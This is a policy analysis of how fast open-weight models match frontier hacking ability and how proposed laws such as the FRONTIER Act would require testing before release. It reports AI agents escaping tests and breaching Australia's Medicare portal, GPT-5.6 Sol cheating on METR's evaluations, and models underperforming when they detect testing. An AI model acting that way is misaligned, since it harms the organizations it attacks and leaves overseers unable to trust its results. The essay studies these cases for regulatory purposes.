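### How far open models lag

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But *How far behind are open models*, which compares results on public and private benchmarks, suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's index, the lag would be nearly eight months.

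Hacking ability matters more here than general ability. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that February. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The Decoder reported that a separate study by Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months on offensive cyber tasks.

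AISI has few simulated networks, so it regards the seven-month figure as weaker evidence. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it failed to keep track of a long task. Its staff made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, which probably makes the lag look slightly longer than it is. Most importantly, AISI warned that the estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the jumps made by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

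Two open models soon provided some evidence on that. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 on July 23, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of exploit, which the best closed models reached on about half the flaws.

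GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. By this measure, an open model caught up with Mythos in 143 days.

But ExploitBench is a single benchmark. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier, in an October 2026 estimate based on an index of cyber abilities. Counted back from GLM-5.3's August release, that lag places it at roughly the frontier level of early 2026, before Mythos. Z.ai's own figures show GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but behind both at exploiting them. It probably matches Mythos Preview at some tasks but not others.

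### How fast the law has moved

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its rules for providers of general-purpose models, including a duty to manage serious risks, took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

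In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organizations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It may also face a dispute over its authority. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not cover models still in testing, but a Commission official argued that it applies once a model escapes a test and affects the EU market.

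#### The Medicare incident

A government may take months even to learn of an incident. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

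OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

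Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

About 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and the other 29 passed afterwards. A duty to report incidents promptly could remove most of the second delay. Australia is considering such a duty, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. Shortening the first delay would require better monitoring of agents as they run. A rule that applied only at release would not have helped, because the model was unreleased, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian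 inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

#### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The next day, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the FTC had not said whether it had found violations or what action might follow. In mid-October, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The inquiry was still gathering evidence of possible consumer protection violations at that point, and it does not address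 whether a model should be on the market.

### Comparing the two

All dates in the table are from 2026 unless it gives another year.

| Development | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spread** | | | |
| A rival's model also finishes The Last Ones | Mythos announced, April 7 | GPT-5.5 released, April 23 | 16 days |
| An open-weight model finishes it once in ten attempts | Mythos announced, April 7 | Kimi K3 assessed, July 23 | 107 days |
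| An open-weight model roughly matches Mythos on ExploitBench | Mythos announced, April 7 | GLM-5.3 weights published, August 28 | 143 days |
| **Law and government** | | | |
| The EU gains power to enforce its duties | Act in force, August 1, 2024 | August 2 | 2 years |
| The EU first uses that power | August 2 | First formal requests, August 29 | 27 days |
| The EU considers proceedings over escaped agents | OpenAI's disclosure, July | No proceedings by December 4 | Over 4 months |
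| Australia learns of the Medicare breach | Breach, June 19 | OpenAI's email, September 10 | 83 days |
| Australia's parliament questions OpenAI | Breach, June 19 | Hearing, October 6 | 109 days |
| The FTC demands documents | Inquiry opened, summer | Subpoenas, mid-October | Exact start not public |

The EU's two years were a planned transition to give companies time to prepare, and the Commission used its powers within a month of getting them. The US Commerce Department used existing powers to restrict Mythos about two months after the model was announced. Governments can therefore act within weeks when the law is already in place. But a legislature that starts drafting only after a dangerous model appears will probably finish long after open models have caught up. Investigations are faster than legislation but still take months, about as long as open models take to catch up.

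This is a good reason to pass a law before it is needed. It does not show that every model should need approval before release, because an authority can order a developer to switch off a hosted model. The argument for a check before release is much stronger for open-weight models, because no later order can withdraw them.

### Whether foreign models defeat a national rule

If abilities spread this quickly, a national release rule may look pointless. A US licensing authority could not have stopped Z.ai, a Chinese company, from publishing GLM-5.3. A US rule could even help Chinese companies. Washington's restriction that took Fable 5 offline in June created an opening for Z.ai's previous model, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026).

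One country cannot contain a dangerous ability permanently. The strongest open-weight models in these tests are Chinese, so a US ban on publishing weights would currently change little. But US companies are still the first to build models with the most dangerous cyber abilities. A rule requiring them to give defenders early access would give defenders time to prepare before a comparable foreign model appears. If a US company instead published its weights immediately, attackers would have the same abilities without that delay.

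The time open models take to catch up therefore limits the benefit of a national rule. Suppose an authority blocks general release of a model for two years, but an equally capable open model appears after six months. For the remaining 18 months, the restriction burdens legitimate users and protects hardly anyone. Authorities should review such orders whenever a comparable open model appears.

Rapid spread from abroad is also a problem for light-touch regulation that relies on lawsuits. An American hospital would probably find it very hard to collect damages from a foreign developer such as Z.ai.

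Foreign developers may also choose to be careful. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments two weeks before publishing it. An observer quoted by Baptista and Chen of Reuters saw the delay as a sign that Chinese companies were managing the risks of open weights better. But two weeks is a short head start, and US law did not require Z.ai to give any.

### What a few months can buy

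A delay lets defenders use the better model to search for flaws while most attackers have only weaker models. The delay helps most with software that has active maintainers and automatic updates.

Fixing the flaws takes longer. By late May, Anthropic had reported roughly 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers. At the pace of Project Glasswing's first six weeks, the maintainers would have patched only about 240 of them by the day GLM-5.3's weights appeared. The actual number patched may be higher, since many of the reports were new in May, but Anthropic was also still finding flaws to report.

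Open-source developers often publish corrected code before users receive the update, which can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for Firefox into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Once attackers have a model like this, developers have to get each published fix to users before attackers exploit the flaw. A head start over attackers would be most useful if software companies used it to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

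A few months is not enough time to replace a hospital's old equipment, and it will not help organizations that neglect basic security. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run attacks observed so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, which defenders could have fixed without an advanced model.

Delay also hurts defenders who do not get early access. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, claims that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and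 a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument is convincing for a technology company with engineers who can act on what a model finds. A hospital without such staff would gain little from an open model or from early access alone.

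## How mandatory evaluation before release would work

No federal law in the United States requires anyone to test an AI model before its developer releases it. A law requiring this would have to specify which models it covers, who tests them, what result counts as failing, who can stop a release, and for how long.

Testing alone would not satisfy critics of light-touch regulation. A duty to test makes a developer look for dangers, a duty to publish lets outsiders see what it found, and an audit checks whether it kept its promises. But a developer could meet all three requirements and still release a model it knew could help people make a nerve agent, if its own safety plan allowed it. Preventing that requires a separate power to block releases, which US state laws on frontier models generally lack.

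### Which models a law covers

A testing law has to apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, so legislators rely on things a developer can measure beforehand, mainly the computing power used in training and the money a company earns or spends. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July as H.R. 9925, uses both. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in California's vetoed SB 1047. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers), so a developer cannot avoid the law by doing most of the work after the initial training. The count excludes the computing a finished model uses when it reasons at length.

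The bill adds duties according to the company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly outside audit |
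| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

This spares small companies the cost of an audit, but a company must exceed both figures to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on research without selling anything would need no audit, even if it was using a very dangerous model internally.

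The computing threshold may also become outdated. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review it every two years but could only raise it. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take an eighth of that in three years, and a new model with the same ability would fall outside the law until Congress amended it. The EU's AI Act deals with this better. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that figure with comparable abilities.

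### Who does the testing

The developer is the cheapest tester and knows the model best, but it wants to sell it. A private evaluator has less stake in the result, but someone has to pay it. A government agency has no product to sell and can use classified information, but it may struggle to hire enough experts.

The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers. A very large developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which would need a license from the Commerce Department and have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to Commerce and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to decide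 whether the corrections were adequate.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it. But it would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by those models, except for willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Developers would remain liable, whereas Dean Ball's proposal would protect certified developers from some lawsuits. The verifier's immunity should make it easier to find companies willing to do the work, but it leaves the threat of losing the license as the main reason to do it well.

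None of this has to happen before a release. A developer could publish its report on a new model the same day it put the model on sale. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, but the bill does not require the developer to wait for the result.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to do the testing. He argues that outside organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews, according to MeriTalk. His American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10 with the Republican Mike Lawler, would give the task to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign computer systems and protects US government ones. The NSA is an obvious choice for testing hacking ability but less obvious for biology, so it would probably need help from other agencies.

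The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would have the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, run a testing program for advanced AI models. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. They could not release an advanced model without complying, but compliance means taking part, so a bad test result would not by itself stop a release.

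An agency that receives a model's weights can test the model more thoroughly, for example by training it further to remove its refusals. But thieves could then steal the model from the agency as well as from the developer. A law could reduce this risk by having the agency run its tests on the developer's servers.

### What counts as failing

A rule could block the release of any model with a dangerous ability, or only of those whose safeguards are too weak to contain it. The first option is simpler to apply, but it would have kept Mythos from the companies that used it to repair their software. The second allows companies to release a dangerous model under restrictions, but testers then have to judge the safeguards as well as the model.

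The FRONTIER Act takes the second approach. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control. Information that is already public does not count. The definition leaves out harms that are large only when added across incidents, such as a hundred separate AI-assisted frauds costing $20 million each.

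A verifier would then ask whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model can meet this standard even if its developer leaves out a safeguard that is well worth its cost. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. It would pass, because the expected loss is only $5 billion. If a $100 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster, it would save $2.5 billion in expected losses. Shavell's standard of efficient care would require the developer to add it, but the definition does not. The bill also doesn't specify whose estimate of the benefits to use, and the developer will usually have the most optimistic one.

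Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion but covers fewer dangers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons.

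All these standards assume that testers can measure the danger accurately, which is a separate problem.

### One model under the American AI Security Act

Suppose the American AI Security Act were law and a company wanted to release Kestrel, an imaginary model that the law covers. The company would first give the NSA access to Kestrel and to information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days to find out whether Kestrel could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

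By day 30, the NSA has found that Kestrel can take over weakly defended networks, but it has not finished testing the safeguards. It uses the single 30-day extension described in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. On day 60, it recommends that the company offer advanced hacking features only to vetted customers and fix a flaw in the filter that applies to everyone else. The company generally has to carry out these recommendations before releasing Kestrel. If the NSA had not completed its review by day 60, the company could have released Kestrel anyway.

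Unlike drug approval, the rule allows release after a missed deadline, which keeps an understaffed or hostile agency from blocking a model by doing nothing. But the agency is most likely to miss the deadline for the models that are hardest to test, which may also be the most dangerous. The rule therefore depends heavily on staffing. If developers submitted 20 models and major updates a year and each occupied a team for the full 60 days, the NSA would need at least four teams to keep up.

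A better rule might keep the deadline but treat open-weight models differently, because the company could not withdraw Kestrel after publishing its weights. For those models, it could require a completed review before release and let the developer ask a court to order a decision if the agency takes too long.

A full 60-day review would also use up between 30% and 50% of the time before similar abilities spread, because open models trail closed ones by about four to seven months on cyber tasks. Defenders could use those two months for repairs if the law allowed them early access. Otherwise the review would protect them from attackers using Kestrel but also delay their own use of it.

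The bill covers substantial modifications as well as first releases. This matters because a later version can be more dangerous than the first, as happened with Mythos. But a company that made a substantial change every two months could be under review almost all year. Regulations would have to distinguish new abilities from minor updates, and the difference may become clear only after testing.

MeriTalk's account of the bill does not specify whether the NSA could recommend against release altogether or how a company could appeal. Both matter because binding recommendations can amount to a refusal.

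### Who can stop a model, and how a developer can appeal

The FRONTIER Act has no fixed review period, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order if developing, releasing or internally using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could suspend the model, or allow it only for particular users or purposes or under particular safeguards. The Secretary could therefore limit access to selected defenders, much as Project Glasswing does.

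The procedure has strict deadlines. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Kestrel's developer.

| Day | What can happen |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | If the developer asked on day 10, the Secretary must decide by now |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
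| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to correct the problem before issuing a provisional order, but can skip this step if the danger leaves no time. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The developer can ask at any time for the order to end and must get an answer within 14 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

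A court could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Kestrel's developer might therefore lose six weeks of sales before a court heard its objections. The court could then overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but courts applying that standard usually give officials considerable freedom on technical questions.

The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a government lawyer could argue that a risk is imminent because it exists today, even if nobody expects an attack soon. A court might read the term more narrowly, but developers would have little certainty until one ruled.

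The fine for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day. A company with revenue of $36.5 billion a year takes in $100 million a day, so the fine might not stop it. People who deliberately broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably deter executives much more.

Anthropic's draft would give the decision to a judge. CNA reports that Commerce would have to ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, and no other part of the government could do so. This better protects companies from an official who wants to punish them, but it is slower unless the judge can act within hours. Anthropic has a clear interest in that protection, since the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty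 reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Both proposals would also limit the government's current powers. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed on that ground. This might have prevented the export restriction on Mythos, though an administration could still try to justify such a measure on other grounds, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival. The bill therefore serves partly to protect developers from improvised controls like those of 2026.

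Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to Lieu's office.

### After release

Users often find abilities that testers missed, so a review before release cannot be the last check. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that learned of a new danger would have seven days to withdraw its earlier approval in a supplemental report. If the danger was imminent, the verifier would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to Commerce, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if someone's life was in immediate danger.

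OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach would have broken the 72-hour rule only if the breach counted as a critical safety incident. It might have counted as "loss of control" of a model, but the bill doesn't define that term. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report the breach to the US Commerce Department, and the bill doesn't require a developer to warn the victim.

Unlike a rule that begins at release, the bill covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers would send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use at least every three months, or on another schedule that Commerce accepts. The government could still be unaware of a model like Mythos for most of a quarter. If the developer then shared the model confidentially with selected companies, it could delay publishing its report for security reasons, but it would have to give Commerce the report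 by the time those companies got access.

An emergency order would also apply to modified versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its answers. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly helped the developer break it. The order would do little once the weights were public. The bill treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a substantial modification, which requires a new report, but the developer could publish the report and the weights together. To stop the release, Commerce would need to learn of the plan beforehand some other way.

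### What existing law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to mandatory evaluation. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model around the time they put it on the market. They also generally bring in independent evaluators, though the code allows exceptions.

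The AI Office does not have to approve a model before it goes on sale. But the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU combines a duty to test with a power to act after release, which may be enough for hosted models but not for open weights.

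California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. No state official tests the model or can refuse its release.

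New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original version also prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the law firm DLA Piper concluded that the House draft behind the FRONTIER Act appeared to draw on all three states' laws.

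SB 1047 would have gone further than any of these state laws. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without waiting for an agency, and the attorney general could have sued if they were wrong. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size rather than by how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

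### The federal proposals compared

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different approach. Developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, wrote that the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the tests and had not published the bill's text. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts on the tests.

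The table also includes the November revision of the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) draws on Politico's reporting to describe the revision.

| Proposal | Who checks the model | Who can stop it | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Department of Energy | Nobody on the basis of a bad result; release is illegal without taking part | No express override |
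| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developer and outside auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new ones | No reported change | Overrides only less stringent state laws |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Under negotiation | The government, with a challenge in federal court | Overrides state AI laws |
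| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Developer and registered independent evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Overrides certain state laws, including California's |
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | NSA, before release | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Not reported |

Anthropic's spokesperson told Bloomberg that its bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. That is accurate, but only the American AI Security Act would have a government agency examine every covered model before release and make the company act on the findings, which makes it the closest of the six proposals to what the critics call for. The others mostly let a company release its model unless someone already has evidence of a serious danger, so they depend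 on developers and private evaluators to find and report that evidence.

### What the bills would do to state law

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules on AI developers' incident reporting, outside audits and disclosure of catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model, if the requirement concerned catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws that don't target developers, so ordinary tort claims would survive.

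The scope of the override is not entirely clear. The bill prohibits states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a state might argue that existing duties are not new. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years unless Congress renewed the ban. The July bill covers a narrower range of laws but has no expiry date, so states could not resume regulating if federal officials enforced it weakly.

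The November revision would instead make federal law a minimum. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is weaker than the federal 72 hours, so the federal rule would replace it. A state could still keep or adopt a 24-hour rule. This would better suit critics who expect weak federal enforcement. But developers would have to follow several sets of rules, and courts would have to decide which law is stricter when one has a shorter deadline and the other covers more incidents.

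Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep their full authority if there is no strong federal law, and its draft would override some state laws once a federal law was in place. These positions are consistent if the federal law is strong. A state that agreed to them would have to trust Commerce to use its power to go to court.

### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and every bill that has not passed by then lapses. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act will have to reintroduce them.

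Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a larger package in December. By December, he had not agreed to Trahan's revision, and she was considering going ahead without him. In the Senate, Republican negotiators John Thune and Ted Cruz will lose their positions as majority leader and committee chair. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

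Democrats also disagree among themselves. In June, the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Lieu, rejected Obernolte and Trahan's draft as a basis for "productive dialogue", as Hendrix reports. Lieu and Gottheimer, another founding co-chair, have since proposed their own bills, which would put different departments in charge. To reach a compromise, lawmakers would have to choose between Commerce, Homeland Security and the NSA, or divide the work among them.

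Even a united Democratic Party would need Republican votes. Its 56 senators would need four Republicans to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets a minority block most bills. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives if every member voted. Trump has repeatedly rejected new guardrails, but his administration wants Congress to override state AI laws. Such preemption is therefore probably the most valuable thing Democrats could offer him in exchange for mandatory testing, but Trahan's revision offers less of it than the bill she wrote with Obernolte.

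## Whether tests before release can find the danger

The value of a legal duty to test depends on how well the tests distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. If they can't, some dangerous models will be released with official approval and some harmless ones will be held back. Many people who build and study these tests agree that they are unreliable, so the dispute is mostly about whether they are still worth requiring.

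### Why tests miss dangers

Testers may not try hard enough to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities, which makes the model look safer than it is. Attackers can keep trying for as long as a model is available, whereas the NSA would have 30 to 60 days under the American AI Security Act. Testers can also run out of difficult tasks, as AISI did with Mythos. Users may then find ways to improve a model after its release.

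Results also depend on the form of the test. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and testers cannot predict the difference from one format. If a law required a score of 90%, a model might pass with multiple-choice questions and fail with open-ended ones. The paper recommends testing a model in every setup that its developer and business customers plan to use, including as an agent. That would catch more problems but would still miss setups that only an attacker would think of.

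The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, calls the difference between test results and what happens in the real world the "evaluation gap". It finds that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, that good scores often fail to predict behavior with real users, and that testers cannot anticipate every way a general-purpose model might fail. In one study it cites, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. The report also warns that failing to find risks does not show that the risks are low, particularly if the testers had limited access or resources.

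Some models can also recognize when they are being tested. The experts report that this became more common during 2025, and that in experiments some models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyzes the general problem for testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a certain feature is present, and this feature appears in one of every 100,000 test inputs but in one of every 100 real ones. A tester who tries 10,000 inputs has less than a 10% chance of seeing the misbehavior. With a million real requests a day, the model would misbehave about 10,000 times daily.

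The feature may be ordinary, like snow for a self-driving car that engineers tested mostly in good weather. They can add snow to the test. But if a model behaves differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, more tests of the same kind will not help.

Tests can also raise false alarms. The international experts note that test results often overstate how useful a model is in practice, because real tasks are messier. A model that took over AISI's undefended simulated networks might fail against a real company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that few evaluations involve a representative number of human participants. The trial with 153 novices suggests that a model may answer virology questions very well and still be little help to a novice at a laboratory bench.

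### What a pass or a failure would mean

Suppose regulators test 1,000 models over many years, and 50 of them are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It therefore catches 40 dangerous models, misses 10 and flags 95 safe ones. Before the test, each model had a 5% chance of being dangerous. That chance falls to about 1.2% (10 of 865) for a model that passes and rises to about 30% (40 of 135) for a model that is flagged.

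The table also includes a test that catches only half of the dangerous models, and a case where dangerous models are ten times rarer.

| Case | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dangerous, test catches 80% | 10 | 95 | 1.2% | 30% |
| 50 dangerous, test catches 50% | 25 | 95 | 2.8% | 21% |
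| 5 dangerous, test catches 80% | 1 | About 100 | 0.1% | 4% |

In the first case, an automatic ban on flagged models would stop 40 dangerous models but also block 95 safe ones. The ban does more good than harm if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as blocking a safe one, and for a model that could cause mass deaths the ratio is surely much higher. But if dangerous models are rare, as in the last row, the ban would block about 25 safe models for every dangerous one. A flag is therefore a better reason for further tests or restricted access than for an automatic ban, since those measures do much less harm when the flag is wrong.

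A pass is useful evidence in all three cases but proves little by itself. In the first case, ten dangerous models would go on sale with a certificate. If the law also gave developers immunity from lawsuits for passing, as some schemes that offer liability protection in return for certification might, the developers of those ten models would have less reason to look for what the test had missed.

A real regulator would not know any of these percentages. To measure how often a test catches dangerous models, testers need models they already know to be dangerous, and there are very few. If they had five and the test caught four, the best estimate would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 99%. So a regulator could believe it had the test in the first row when it had the one in the second.

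### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task the model completes half the time. METR normally gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden material that described the expected answer.

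The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

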